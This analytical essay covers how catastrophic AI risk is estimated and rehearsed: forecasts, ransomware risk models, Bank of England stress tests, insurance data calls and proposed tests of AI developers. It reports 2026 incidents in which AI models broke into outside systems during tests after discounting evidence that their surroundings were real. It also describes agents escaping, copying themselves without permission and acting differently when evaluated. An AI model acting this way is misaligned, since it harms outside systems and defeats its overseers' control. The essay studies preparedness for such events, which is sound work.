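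AI Impacts gave differently worded questions to different respondents. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this outcome at any time, but 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Despite knowing a great deal about AI, the researchers made the same mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

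### Which disaster, and by when?

The table converts several estimates into yearly rates to make a chance "by 2100" easier to compare with a chance "within a decade". The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few of the people who gave the estimates believe.

| Who estimated it | Event and period | Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
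| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1% |

The last two are personal estimates. Hinton is a computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI, and Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger, whose estimate the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, also judged that current models were low-risk. Such estimates are not a representative sample of informed opinion, because worried people have more reason to publish a number.

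Some estimates are too vague to include in the table. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but he didn't give a timeframe or say what would count as going badly.

The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it for harm such as several million deaths. The tournament's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. A California law on AI sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone could consistently think that a catastrophe by California's definition is likely within ten years and that one by the tournament's definition is very unlikely this century.

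### How accurate are forecasters on AI?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

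Forecasts for 2025 were mostly better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

A broader review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics by much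 more. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to score and included Todd's own, so the sample is not neutral. But its results match the tournament's, and both are reasons to doubt that superforecasters are the safest guide to AI.

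### Why a good record on capabilities doesn't settle the risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, so they should probably raise their estimates of the danger somewhat, but those mistakes aren't enough to determine by how much.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all work by 2040, and a 2% chance of extinction if it does. Ben puts the two chances at 60% and 30%. If extinction can happen only in this way, Ann's overall estimate is 0.6% and Ben's is 18%. Suppose such an AI then arrives in 2030. Ben's forecast of AI progress was better than Ann's, but her estimate of the chance of extinction rises to 2% and his to 30%. They still disagree by a factor of 15, and they can't tell from anything that has happened so far who is right about the risk of extinction from such an AI.

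AI's abilities can be a poor guide to their effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI improved much faster than they predicted. Someone who had estimated the economic effects from test scores alone might have done worse. Catastrophic effects may not be as slow to appear, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to change how they work.

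Waiting a few years also won't let anyone score the extinction estimates, because even the experts' 3% implies about a 99.85% chance that humanity survives the first four years, and nobody would be left to score them if it didn't.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Some researchers have returned to the Reactor Safety Study's method and tried to build an estimate from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

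One of their models covers ransomware gangs of roughly ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline calculation, which leaves out AI, a gang has to get through nine uncertain steps.

| Step | Chance of success, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Break in through a vulnerable web application | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's privileges | 70% |
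| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect sensitive data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

If 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

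To estimate how much AI would help attackers, Murray's team asked cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely a gang would be to break in if its AI could solve a particular hacking puzzle. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons and then answered again. Because the nine models need thousands of estimates, the team also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.

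A computer then drew values at random from the experts' ranges 100,000 times and multiplied them. For gangs with unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of results from the imaginary experts' answers ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion in annual losses, a roughly 200-fold range. The most common result was about $103 million. This is almost the same as the figure without AI, but that figure came from a single multiplication, not from the simulation, so the similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the imaginary experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

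Even the number of gangs depends on a series of guesses. Murray's team started with 700 criminal groups and assumed that about 200 were the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those attack medium-sized companies, that 40% of this smaller group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups still remaining break in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs. But the published figures they found for the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data ranged from 30% to 96%. Using 90% instead of 40% for the data theft step would give 21 gangs and an expected loss of about $215 million.

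Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If the true chance at each of the nine steps is 1.1 times the estimate, the true chance of getting through all nine is 2.4 times the estimate.

Researchers can check a model of ordinary crime against real data. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, the model implies about $600 million a year in ransoms. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments counted $813 million in 2024, which is fairly close for such a rough calculation. Nobody could make the same check on a model of an attack that kills a million people.

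Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the numbers let experts pinpoint their disagreements. The model can also help defenders compare measures. For example, halving a gang's chance of spreading to other machines halves the expected loss, whether there are 10 gangs or 40, provided the gangs don't find a way around the new defence.

### Searching for hazards and checking the answers

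Murray's nine scenarios were mostly familiar crimes, chosen partly because they had often happened before. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors proposed a more systematic search in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), assessors go through what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They look for harm that might result from its strengths as well as its weaknesses. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever would make it possible. They then give each risk a broad band instead of a single probability, and record the assumptions behind it.

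This is a better way to look for attacks that nobody has tried, and the bands discourage false precision. But assessors still have to choose a band, and for a catastrophe they have little to base the choice on.

Jackson, Wisakanto and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and listed remaining problems in modelling AI risk. Models of AI catastrophes can't be checked against past events, as flood models can, because no such catastrophe has happened and near misses are poorly documented. Modellers often treat the steps in a scenario as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most models also assume that defenders don't adapt. Using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, especially if later AI models can detect that someone is evaluating them.

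The workshop paper suggests that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they leave out most of the possible scenarios. That is true only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, and the ransomware example shows how easily one could be. Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining several models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that were recently accurate, and nobody knows which models of an AI catastrophe have been accurate. A more modest suggestion is to look for rankings that the models share. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

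Loss of control is harder to model than misuse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that an AI system may do what its developers trained it to do and still cause harm, so there may be no broken part whose failure rate could be measured. That paper and Chin therefore describe how things could go wrong without assigning probabilities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which had more than 100 contributors, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI "an important open area of research", which suggests that the methods aren't ready.

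### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed real incidents that researchers could count. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

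These incidents show that a model can cause unauthorised harm outside a test while pursuing the task it was given. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because it isn't clear which test runs to count. Suppose four break-ins occurred in 100,000 test runs, but only 40 of those runs had an accidental internet connection. The rate is 1 in 25,000 of all runs, or 1 in 10 of the runs in which a break-in was possible. The lower rate might help someone plan next year's tests, and the higher one might help someone decide whether to trust a model with internet access.

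The chance that a break-in leads to a catastrophe is even more uncertain. If there had been ten break-ins and no catastrophes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per break-in was below about 26%. The true chance could be 5% or one in a billion. More incidents would narrow this range only if they resembled the dangerous case, and a model that gets out of a badly configured test may have little in common with one that deliberately evades its developers. Near misses can also reassure people wrongly, as they did NASA's engineers when space shuttles lost foam and still landed safely.

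### Should governments use the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They said a probability can be based on past frequencies, as in car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as for asteroid impacts. AI has neither a suitable set of past cases nor such a theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and nobody can show that any of them is good at judging events this rare. They thought a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify doing so to those who disagree, and that it can't do this with an expert's hunch alone.

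Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommended policies that would help whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative, took seriously the prospect that it could automate AI research, and described society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Building that resilience is close to the capabilities-based planning that Davis recommended to the Pentagon.

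The main reply is the one Bayesians make about terrorism, that a government which refuses to estimate the risk still acts on an unstated estimate. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a proposed law would halve its chance. If the law costs $100 million a year, it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe without it is 0.002% a year. Every rate in the table of estimates is higher than that, so the law is worth passing even on the superforecasters' figures. If the law costs $10 billion a year, the break-even chance is 0.2% a year, and the law is worth passing on Hinton's and Hubinger's figures but not on the tournament's or the survey's.

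But the example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a tiny probability nobody can check shouldn't be the only basis for a costly policy. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, which isn't too high a figure for the end of humanity, the expensive law would break even at 0.002% too, and a law costing $1 trillion a year would break even at 0.2%. With a large enough loss, such a probability could justify almost any restriction.

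Their argument is weaker if they think their own advice avoids the problem. Hospitals, backups and spare power stations would help a country recover from many AI disasters, but not from extinction, which most of the table is about. Anyone who would spend the next billion on resilience instead of prevention must think that extinction is fairly unlikely or that prevention wouldn't work.

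## 2023 to 2026: rehearsals and official tests of AI disasters

US officials began rehearsing AI disasters in 2024, which they can do without agreeing on how likely such disasters are. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise that June in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 people from government agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours discussing how they would respond to a security incident in a system that used AI. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, covered an incident in financial services.

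The main result was a playbook that CISA published in January 2025. It explains what a company might report after an attack on an AI system and what the agency would do with the information. Reporting is voluntary, so a company that shared information freely in an exercise might be slower to do so after a real attack if its lawyers were worried about being sued.

In one of RAND's scenarios for rehearsing loss of control over AI, players act as the American president's senior security advisers during a wave of destructive cyberattacks. They don't know at first whether a foreign government or uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The difference matters because a government can threaten to retaliate against another government but not against software. If agents are responsible, the players may have to consider shutting down computers and networks that people depend on.

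RAND also found that governments lack a common framework for dealing with loss of control. For example, an AI agent might escape from a company in one country and copy itself to computers in another. If the first government treats this as a software fault for the company to fix and the second treats it as an attack, they may spend the first day arguing over who is responsible for dealing with it.

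### The companies rehearse the aftermath

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a person finding a harmful use for a model that is already available.

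The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would then move quickly to shut down AI. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. OpenAI said its own exercises cover "a range of potential scenarios" that it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

In a rehearsal of the aftermath, most of the damage is already done, and the players decide what to tell the public and which bills to support. A containment rehearsal starts earlier, while the harm is still spreading. Engineers have to find every running copy of the model, cloud companies have to cut it off, and somebody has to decide whether to suspend the service for innocent customers as well. Organisers can also time the response. If an escaped agent takes over 20 computers an hour, stopping it after ten hours instead of two leaves 200 computers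 to clean up instead of 40.

Planning for the aftermath may still be useful to the public, just as the draft law from Cygnus was useful in 2020. An AI law debated in advance would probably be better than one written in a panic, but the companies have an obvious interest in its contents.

Sometimes a developer can do little to contain an attack. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies in which a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Anthropic can close an account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it to run on their own computers. The victims then have to contain the attack themselves. Britain's financial regulators were the first to plan an official test of such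 potential victims.

### Parliament asks for a stress test

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that British regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. Its evidence included 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the committee found that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and told them to start.

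The committee also told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year. This status lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

The committee published the replies on 16 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden agreed that stress tests would be valuable and said the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests, but gave no date. An industry group that the Bank helps chair had already published two scenarios that firms could use in their own tests, in which attackers use new AI technologies. The FCA said it was exploring new ways to help protect the country from AI cyberattacks, and the Treasury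 expected to make its first designations during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

The committee had asked specifically for tests of "AI-driven market shocks", and Breeden described two projects closer to that. One analysed how AI might affect the economy and financial markets. The other used simulations to study whether AI trading agents would "herd", meaning that they would all buy or sell at once. For example, 20 funds might each use a similar agent that would sell £500 million of bonds if prices fell by 5%. One such sale might be harmless, but together the agents would try to sell £10 billion into a falling market.

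The Bank can repeat such a simulation thousands of times, which it can't do with a real crash. But the results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones funds will use. Real agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, as AI models now often do.

A market scenario also has to specify what goes wrong with AI. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank was planning for a shock in which AI works so well that it destroys many jobs and businesses. In the Bank's current exercise on private markets, such as loans from investment funds, AI companies instead lose value and the technology's development is held back, according to Rees. A lender to data centres would suffer more if AI companies lost value, while a lender to the software companies that AI might replace would suffer more if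 AI worked very well, so a lender that passed one test could still fail the other.

### A higher bar for "severe but plausible"

Over the next few months, regulators became more worried about cyberattacks than about markets. In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the best AI models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner's cyber abilities, and worked faster and more cheaply.

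Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, wrote to the Treasury Committee on 9 July that success in a simulated environment did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target, and that the most advanced models still struggled to operate covertly. The break-ins that Anthropic began disclosing three weeks later weakened his first point, though they don't show that a model could defeat a large bank's defences.

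The governor's letter also said that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. In events worse than that, firms don't have to keep disruption within the limits they have set, called impact tolerances. Once regulators call simultaneous attacks on several banks plausible, a bank has to prepare for them. The Bank has in effect raised its estimate of the chance of such attacks, without giving a number before or after.

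Bailey wanted future tests to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. An invented example shows why. Five banks have each hired the same specialists to rebuild their systems after an attack. The job takes 10 hours, so each bank would pass a test with a 24-hour limit if tested alone. But the specialists can only work on two banks at a time. If all five are hit together, two recover after 10 hours, two after 20, and the last after 30, which is 6 hours over the limit.

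The Bank was therefore considering whether some critical systems needed stronger forms of recovery. One was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum level of service in the meantime.

In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described three possible futures for AI and cyberattacks. In the best, defenders find and fix software weaknesses fast enough to keep the number of unfixed ones steady. In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but attackers disrupt many of them at once through a shared supplier or through power and telecoms. In the worst, attackers get powerful models quickly, firms adapt slowly and unfixed weaknesses pile up. The Bank gave no probabilities, but it said the outcome would depend on how fast AI improves at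 attacking, how fast attackers get hold of it and how fast firms respond, all of which officials can monitor.

The report argued that even the best case would strain the financial system, because rushed fixes cause failures of their own. Suppose a bank finds and fixes 100 weaknesses a week, and one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, which works out to about five outages a year. If AI then finds 300 weaknesses a week and the bank speeds up to 250 fixes, it will have about 13 outages a year and still end the year with 2,600 weaknesses unfixed.

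### From October's discussions to November's decision

In October, Rees reported that AI was one of the options for the Bank's next "system-wide exploratory scenario", a test of how banks, insurers and investment funds affect each other in a crisis. Officials had not yet chosen one.

In November, the Bank decided to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (formerly the cyber stress test), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the sector as a whole respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. This partly addresses the Treasury Committee's objection to the lack of both cyber and market tests, but leaves a market shock untested for now.

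The Bank of England announced the test in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The report's summary says that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The three futures the Bank set out in July were mainly about human attackers with better tools. If the 2027 scenario also includes agents that nobody is directing, firms will have to plan without assuming that the attacker wants money or will stop when paid.

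The test has important limits. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says that the series is exploratory and that firms important to the whole system take part voluntarily, in rotation. Companies outside the Bank's supervision can join as observers and advisers. An AI developer could therefore help write a realistic scenario without having to show how it would respond. Smaller suppliers might not be included at all, although the July report singled them out as a way for disruption to spread.

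The series is also slow. The Bank of England launched the 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the findings on frontier AI would come out in summer 2028. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so by the time other firms can read the findings, criminals may be able to download models much more capable than those in the scenario. Firms that take part will learn about their own weaknesses sooner.

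Some faster work is under way. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, and the Bank is updating its CBEST tests to reflect how AI can help attackers. In December financial authorities plan to rehearse how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at the same time. Business Quarter also reports a survey in which 88% of responding firms expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. That shows how seriously they take the threat, but their concern may not make them better prepared.

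### Users, victims and developers

These exercises examine different people, and a good result for one group says little about the others.

| Exercise or test | Whom it examines | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | AI companies and agencies responding to an attack on AI | Whether companies would share information in a real incident |
| RAND | Stand-ins for government leaders | Whether anyone could stop the agents |
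| Companies' "day after" planning | Developers, mainly in their dealings with politicians | How quickly they could contain the harm |
| The Bank's trading simulations | AI agents like those that investors might use | How the agents in real use would behave |
| The Bank's 2027 test | Financial firms as victims | Whether a developer could stop its model |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Officials who coordinate the response | Whether firms could restore their services |

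A bank can be a user and a victim at once. Suppose it relies on a developer's model to spot fraudulent payments, and criminals use the same model to attack other banks. The developer suspends the model for everyone, which stops the attack but also switches off the bank's fraud checks. The bank has to choose between delaying payments and letting some fraudulent ones through. A test would miss this problem if it treated the bank only as a victim or measured only whether the developer can shut the model down.

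Designating AI developers as critical third parties would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight, but mainly as suppliers. Breeden explains that the regime is meant to manage the risks from a failure or disruption of suppliers' services. It gives a developer good reason to keep its model running. But a record of uninterrupted service wouldn't show that the developer could turn the model off within minutes, which it might need to do during a loss of control.

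## From 2023: proposals to test AI developers against prescribed disasters

Since at least 2023, researchers have looked to bank stress tests as a model for regulating AI. Later proposals also borrow from insurance and emergency planning. Some would show who pays for an AI disaster, and others would show whether a developer is ready to stop one.

One lesson from banking is that a regulator needs to know what it will do with a bad result. The law professor Kathryn Judge argues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that American supervisors could run a rigorous test in 2009 with less fear of starting a panic because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, some of which could go to weak banks. Barr (2025), of the Federal Reserve, also said this backstop played a big part in the test's success.

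Government money would be less useful to AI developers. If a developer can't find and stop its own agents, a government loan won't help, and publishing the result would show criminals which company to steal from. The nearest equivalent to the Treasury's money would be the power to limit what a developer's systems may do until the developer fixes the problem. A regulator without that power would have a reason to set an easy test.

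Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises case studies, including Judge's, from eight fields. It draws the gentler lesson that regulators in areas such as bank stress testing may use tests mainly to learn about risks and only secondarily to trigger enforcement. That fits Britain's exploratory tests better than the American test, which helps to set each bank's capital requirement. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in tests without penalties.

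An AI developer that pays its own evaluator and sees the test in advance would create a conflict of interest similar to the one in credit ratings before 2008. The banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies helped design some of the securities they rated.

### Limiting what an AI system can reach

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and human extinction is the main example.

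Researchers don't agree on which abilities make a model dangerous, so the playbook mainly recommends reviewing where a system works, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts could give itself more computing power. If its job doesn't require new accounts, the developer can remove that ability without first determining whether the agent would misuse it.

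Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to erode these limits. They argue that once highly capable systems have wide access, some malfunction will probably cause a loss of control eventually. The playbook gives no probability estimate, so "eventually" could describe very different levels of risk. A 5% chance each year would make a disaster within a century about 99% likely, while a 0.1% chance each year would make it about 10% likely. The playbook therefore makes a reasonable case for being prepared but doesn't show how much to spend.

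It also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but it doesn't set out a test of whether a developer's plan would work.

### A data call for AI disasters

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government copy the Treasury's terrorism data call, in which insurers estimate their losses from a prescribed attack. Their immediate reason was Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. That April, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had gathered leading banks to discuss the threats the model posed.

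Under the plan, officials would write a detailed AI disaster scenario every year and insurers would estimate what it would cost. Existing AI war games don't systematically estimate losses. Insurers have the staff and software to do so, and they are used to making such estimates with their own money at stake. A compulsory exercise would also reach more insurers. Carpenter's group cites an estimate of more than 700 insurers in the 2017 data call, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the scenario exercises that Lloyd's ran in 2023. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

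An AI disaster could be global and could set off others, whereas the Treasury's scenarios are mostly local. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that many of the consequences would still be familiar. An insurer that can estimate the cost of a cloud provider's week-long outage can do so whether a person or an AI agent caused it. They add that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving market exists now. But that market has federal support for the largest losses, so its success doesn't show that insurers could manage without that support.

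Carpenter's group also expects underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. The present data call can't do this, because the Treasury asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. An insurer that thinks the scenario is absurd still has to fill in the form. To get this benefit, the government would have to ask for probabilities too.

The insurers' answers would leave out much of the harm. If an AI disaster did $50 billion of damage and insurance covered a fifth of it, the data call would show $10 billion. It also wouldn't show whether the developer could have stopped the disaster after an hour, because the developer wouldn't be tested.

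### What "Dark Speculation" proves

The theory behind the plan comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). (This is Carson Ezell, not the Barry Ezell who defended the use of probabilities for terrorism.) The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Underwriters then estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost, and the agency in charge adds their figures to its estimate of the total risk.

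In the model, catastrophes of each kind occur at random. The chance of one next month is the same whether the last was yesterday or ten years ago. If λ is the average number per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose underwriters think AI-assisted attacks on power grids would happen once every 50 years on average and cost $20 billion each. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million a year.

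An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might still think of such attacks. If π is the chance of that, the analyst's error is on average

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

With a π of 25%, this is −0.75 × $400 million, so the analyst's estimate is $300 million too low. The paper proves this for any number of separate risks, and proves that such analysts also underestimate how widely losses can vary. It adds that scenario writing helps most at the beginning, before other analysts have caught up. (The printed formula for their catching up starts them at the wrong level, but the result holds once that is corrected.)

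These proofs establish less than they seem to, because they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true expected loss. If the true rate of power grid attacks is once in 500 years, the true expected loss is $40 million a year. The underwriters' estimate of $400 million is then $360 million too high, while the unimaginative analyst's estimate of $100 million is only $60 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of losses but assume these mistakes average out to zero. They also assume an analyst who doesn't write scenarios can't have a better estimate than one who does.

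The rate is harder to estimate than the size of the losses, because the events are imagined and there are no past cases to count. The paper leaves the rate to the underwriters' judgment.

*Dark Speculation* keeps the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, so that an underwriter can read a terrifying story and still judge it very unlikely. This is sensible, since people who have spent months on a scenario may become attached to it, but it may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were misled by the details of the story about a Soviet invasion of Poland even though they hadn't written it.

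The assumption that attacks arrive at random is also doubtful, as the paper acknowledges. One new way of breaking into computers could lead to a series of attacks. Five attacks in one month every 50 years and one attack every ten years have the same average rate, but the first pattern could overwhelm responders.

The paper also proves that there is a best time to stop writing scenarios about a given risk, unless it is best never to stop. The rule is to continue while another round of writing is worth at least what it costs. To apply this rule, an agency has to guess the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet.

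To help with prevention, a scenario must include at least one point at which somebody could act differently and reduce the loss. This is the least mathematical part of the paper, but it may be the most useful for testing developers. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. A system that monitors the AI for suspicious requests could alert the authorities before the attack. The scripts of Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion had no such point.

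### What the law already requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring both scenarios and estimates. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

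The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that developers who sign the code must write risk scenarios, estimate the risks and define how much risk they would accept. They send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market and review their risk assessment at least once a year. Loss of control is one of the risks they have to cover.

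Each developer therefore writes its own scenarios and sets its own pass mark, much as British banks set their own impact tolerances. Judge says the tests banks run on themselves still give supervisors separate insight into how well the banks manage risk. But the AI Office can't easily compare two developers that have written different scenarios.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they would respond to "critical safety incidents". Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control, though the law counts it only if it kills or injures someone. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report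 incidents. Under the European code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of these rules tests all developers against the same prescribed disaster or sets a time limit for stopping a model. A developer could report an escaped agent on time and still be unable to turn it off. If the agent took over 20 computers an hour, it would have 1,440 after 72 hours.

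### A stolen model and a disobedient agent

A regulator could fill this gap by timing how developers respond to prescribed events. The two tests here are illustrations with invented numbers. Each time limit runs from the start of the event unless the table gives another starting point.

| What the regulator measures | Stolen model | Agent outside its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the problem | 8 hours | 2 hours |
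| Time to cut off access | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to stop the system | No limit, because the developer can't stop a stolen copy | 6 hours |
| Time to warn others | 12 hours after learning of the theft | 3 hours |

In the first test's scenario, criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals. The national cybersecurity agency writes the scenario with the regulator. They put a harmless file the size of the model on the developer's real storage system, and hired intruders with an employee's password try to copy the file. The developer's security staff don't know the date of the test.

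Suppose the file is 2,000 gigabytes and the intruders can copy 100 gigabytes an hour, so copying all of it would take 20 hours. The ten-hour limit would stop them from getting the whole file even if they copied 50% faster. Now suppose the staff notice the copying after seven hours but wait until the fifteenth for an executive's permission to disconnect the system. The intruders have only three-quarters of the file, but the developer fails the test because it exceeded the ten-hour limit. It also learns that it should let the security staff disconnect the system themselves.

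A second part of the test assumes that thieves already have the whole model. They will attack the first hospital 24 hours after the developer learns of the theft, and hospitals need 12 hours to protect their most exposed systems. The developer therefore has 12 hours to warn the hospitals, and the warning must say what the model can do and what signs of an attack to look for, not just that the company takes security seriously.

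If the developer fails either part, it has to fix the weakness and retake the test. Until it passes, it may not store a more capable model on the same system.

In the second test, an agent that manages customers' cloud computers opens new accounts and starts running copies of itself without permission. An independent evaluator writes the scenario with the cloud companies. The regulator pays the evaluator, which avoids the conflict of interest that rating agencies have. Using a real model would be unwise after the break-ins of 2026, so the evaluator runs a simple scripted program in a sealed copy of the developer's systems.

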